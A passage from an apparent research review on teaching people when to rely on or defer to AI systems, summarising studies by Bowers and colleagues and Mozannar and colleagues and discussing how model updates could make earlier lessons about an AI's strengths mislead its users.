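| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

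Neither the scores nor the quiz results differed significantly. The groups were small, and based on the spread of scores, a difference of less than about 120 points would probably have gone undetected. The quiz was a kind of forward simulation in which people predicted the agent's next move in three situations. The practice group was right 47% of the time, no better than chance, about whether the agent would fly to a single nearby target or to a distant cluster. They did better (89.5%) at predicting how the agent flies to a place it has been sent to, which they could watch directly.

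The groups did play differently. Both familiarised groups sent the sturdier agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did, mostly in the first two rounds, after which the control group began to do the same. The readers relied on the agent most, and many left all the dangerous work to it, which was safe but made it impossible to earn the bonus for finishing early. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent decide for itself, while several others avoided that mode because they didn't understand it. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, but they did not test that combination.

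Experience with machine learning did not prevent wrong expectations. Among people who had read the document or practised, those with such experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, while the others averaged 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced people applied ideas about such agents that did not fit this one.

### When the model changes

Each of these four studies used the same model for the lesson and the test. Developers replace models, and a new version can fail in different places. Mozannar and colleagues note that people must update their understanding of an AI whenever it changes, but they kept their AI fixed and left the problem to later work.

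An update that improves an AI could make the people trained to use it less accurate, as the invented AI for soccer, music and plants shows. A person who has learnt to let the AI answer the soccer and music questions, and to answer the plant questions themselves, gets 84 of 100 right. If an update makes the AI perfect on plants but wrong on half of the soccer questions, the AI alone gets 80 right instead of 60. The person, still following the old lessons, gets 20 right in soccer, 20 in music and 24 in plants. Their total of 64 is lower than both the updated AI's score and their own earlier score.

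The nearest thing to evidence comes from topics the lessons left out. The longer version of *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) separates the nine topics that people had studied from the two they had not. On questions they handed over, taught people scored 51.4 for the studied topics and 43.0 for the others, while untaught people scored about the same on both. We would expect this if the lessons helped only on the topics they covered. But few questions came from the two unstudied topics, and the margin of error there is 17 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

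People correct their expectations of a model when they can see its results. The same authors cite a 2019 study by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in which telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust, but the effect faded quickly once they had watched the model work. After an update, this would help only if people soon learned whether the model was right. People did not learn this in Mozannar and colleagues' test phase, and they do not in much real work.

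Lessons about the task should last longer than lessons about the model. A person who has learnt that invented hotel reviews lack concrete places can use this with any software, but a lesson such as "the AI is bad at plants" is true of only one version. The system from 2023 makes new lessons easy to produce, because no expert has to write them. After an update, it would need the new model's answers to a set of cases that the model has not trained on. People's own answers to those cases would still be valid, but the record of when they relied on the old model might not be.

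Old lessons may also interfere with new ones. In the learner model for handing over questions, examples never lose their influence, so a new lesson about soccer would have to outweigh the old one. If people remember in this way, a teacher would have to choose examples that are more like the upcoming questions than the old examples are, or tell people which of their lessons to discard.
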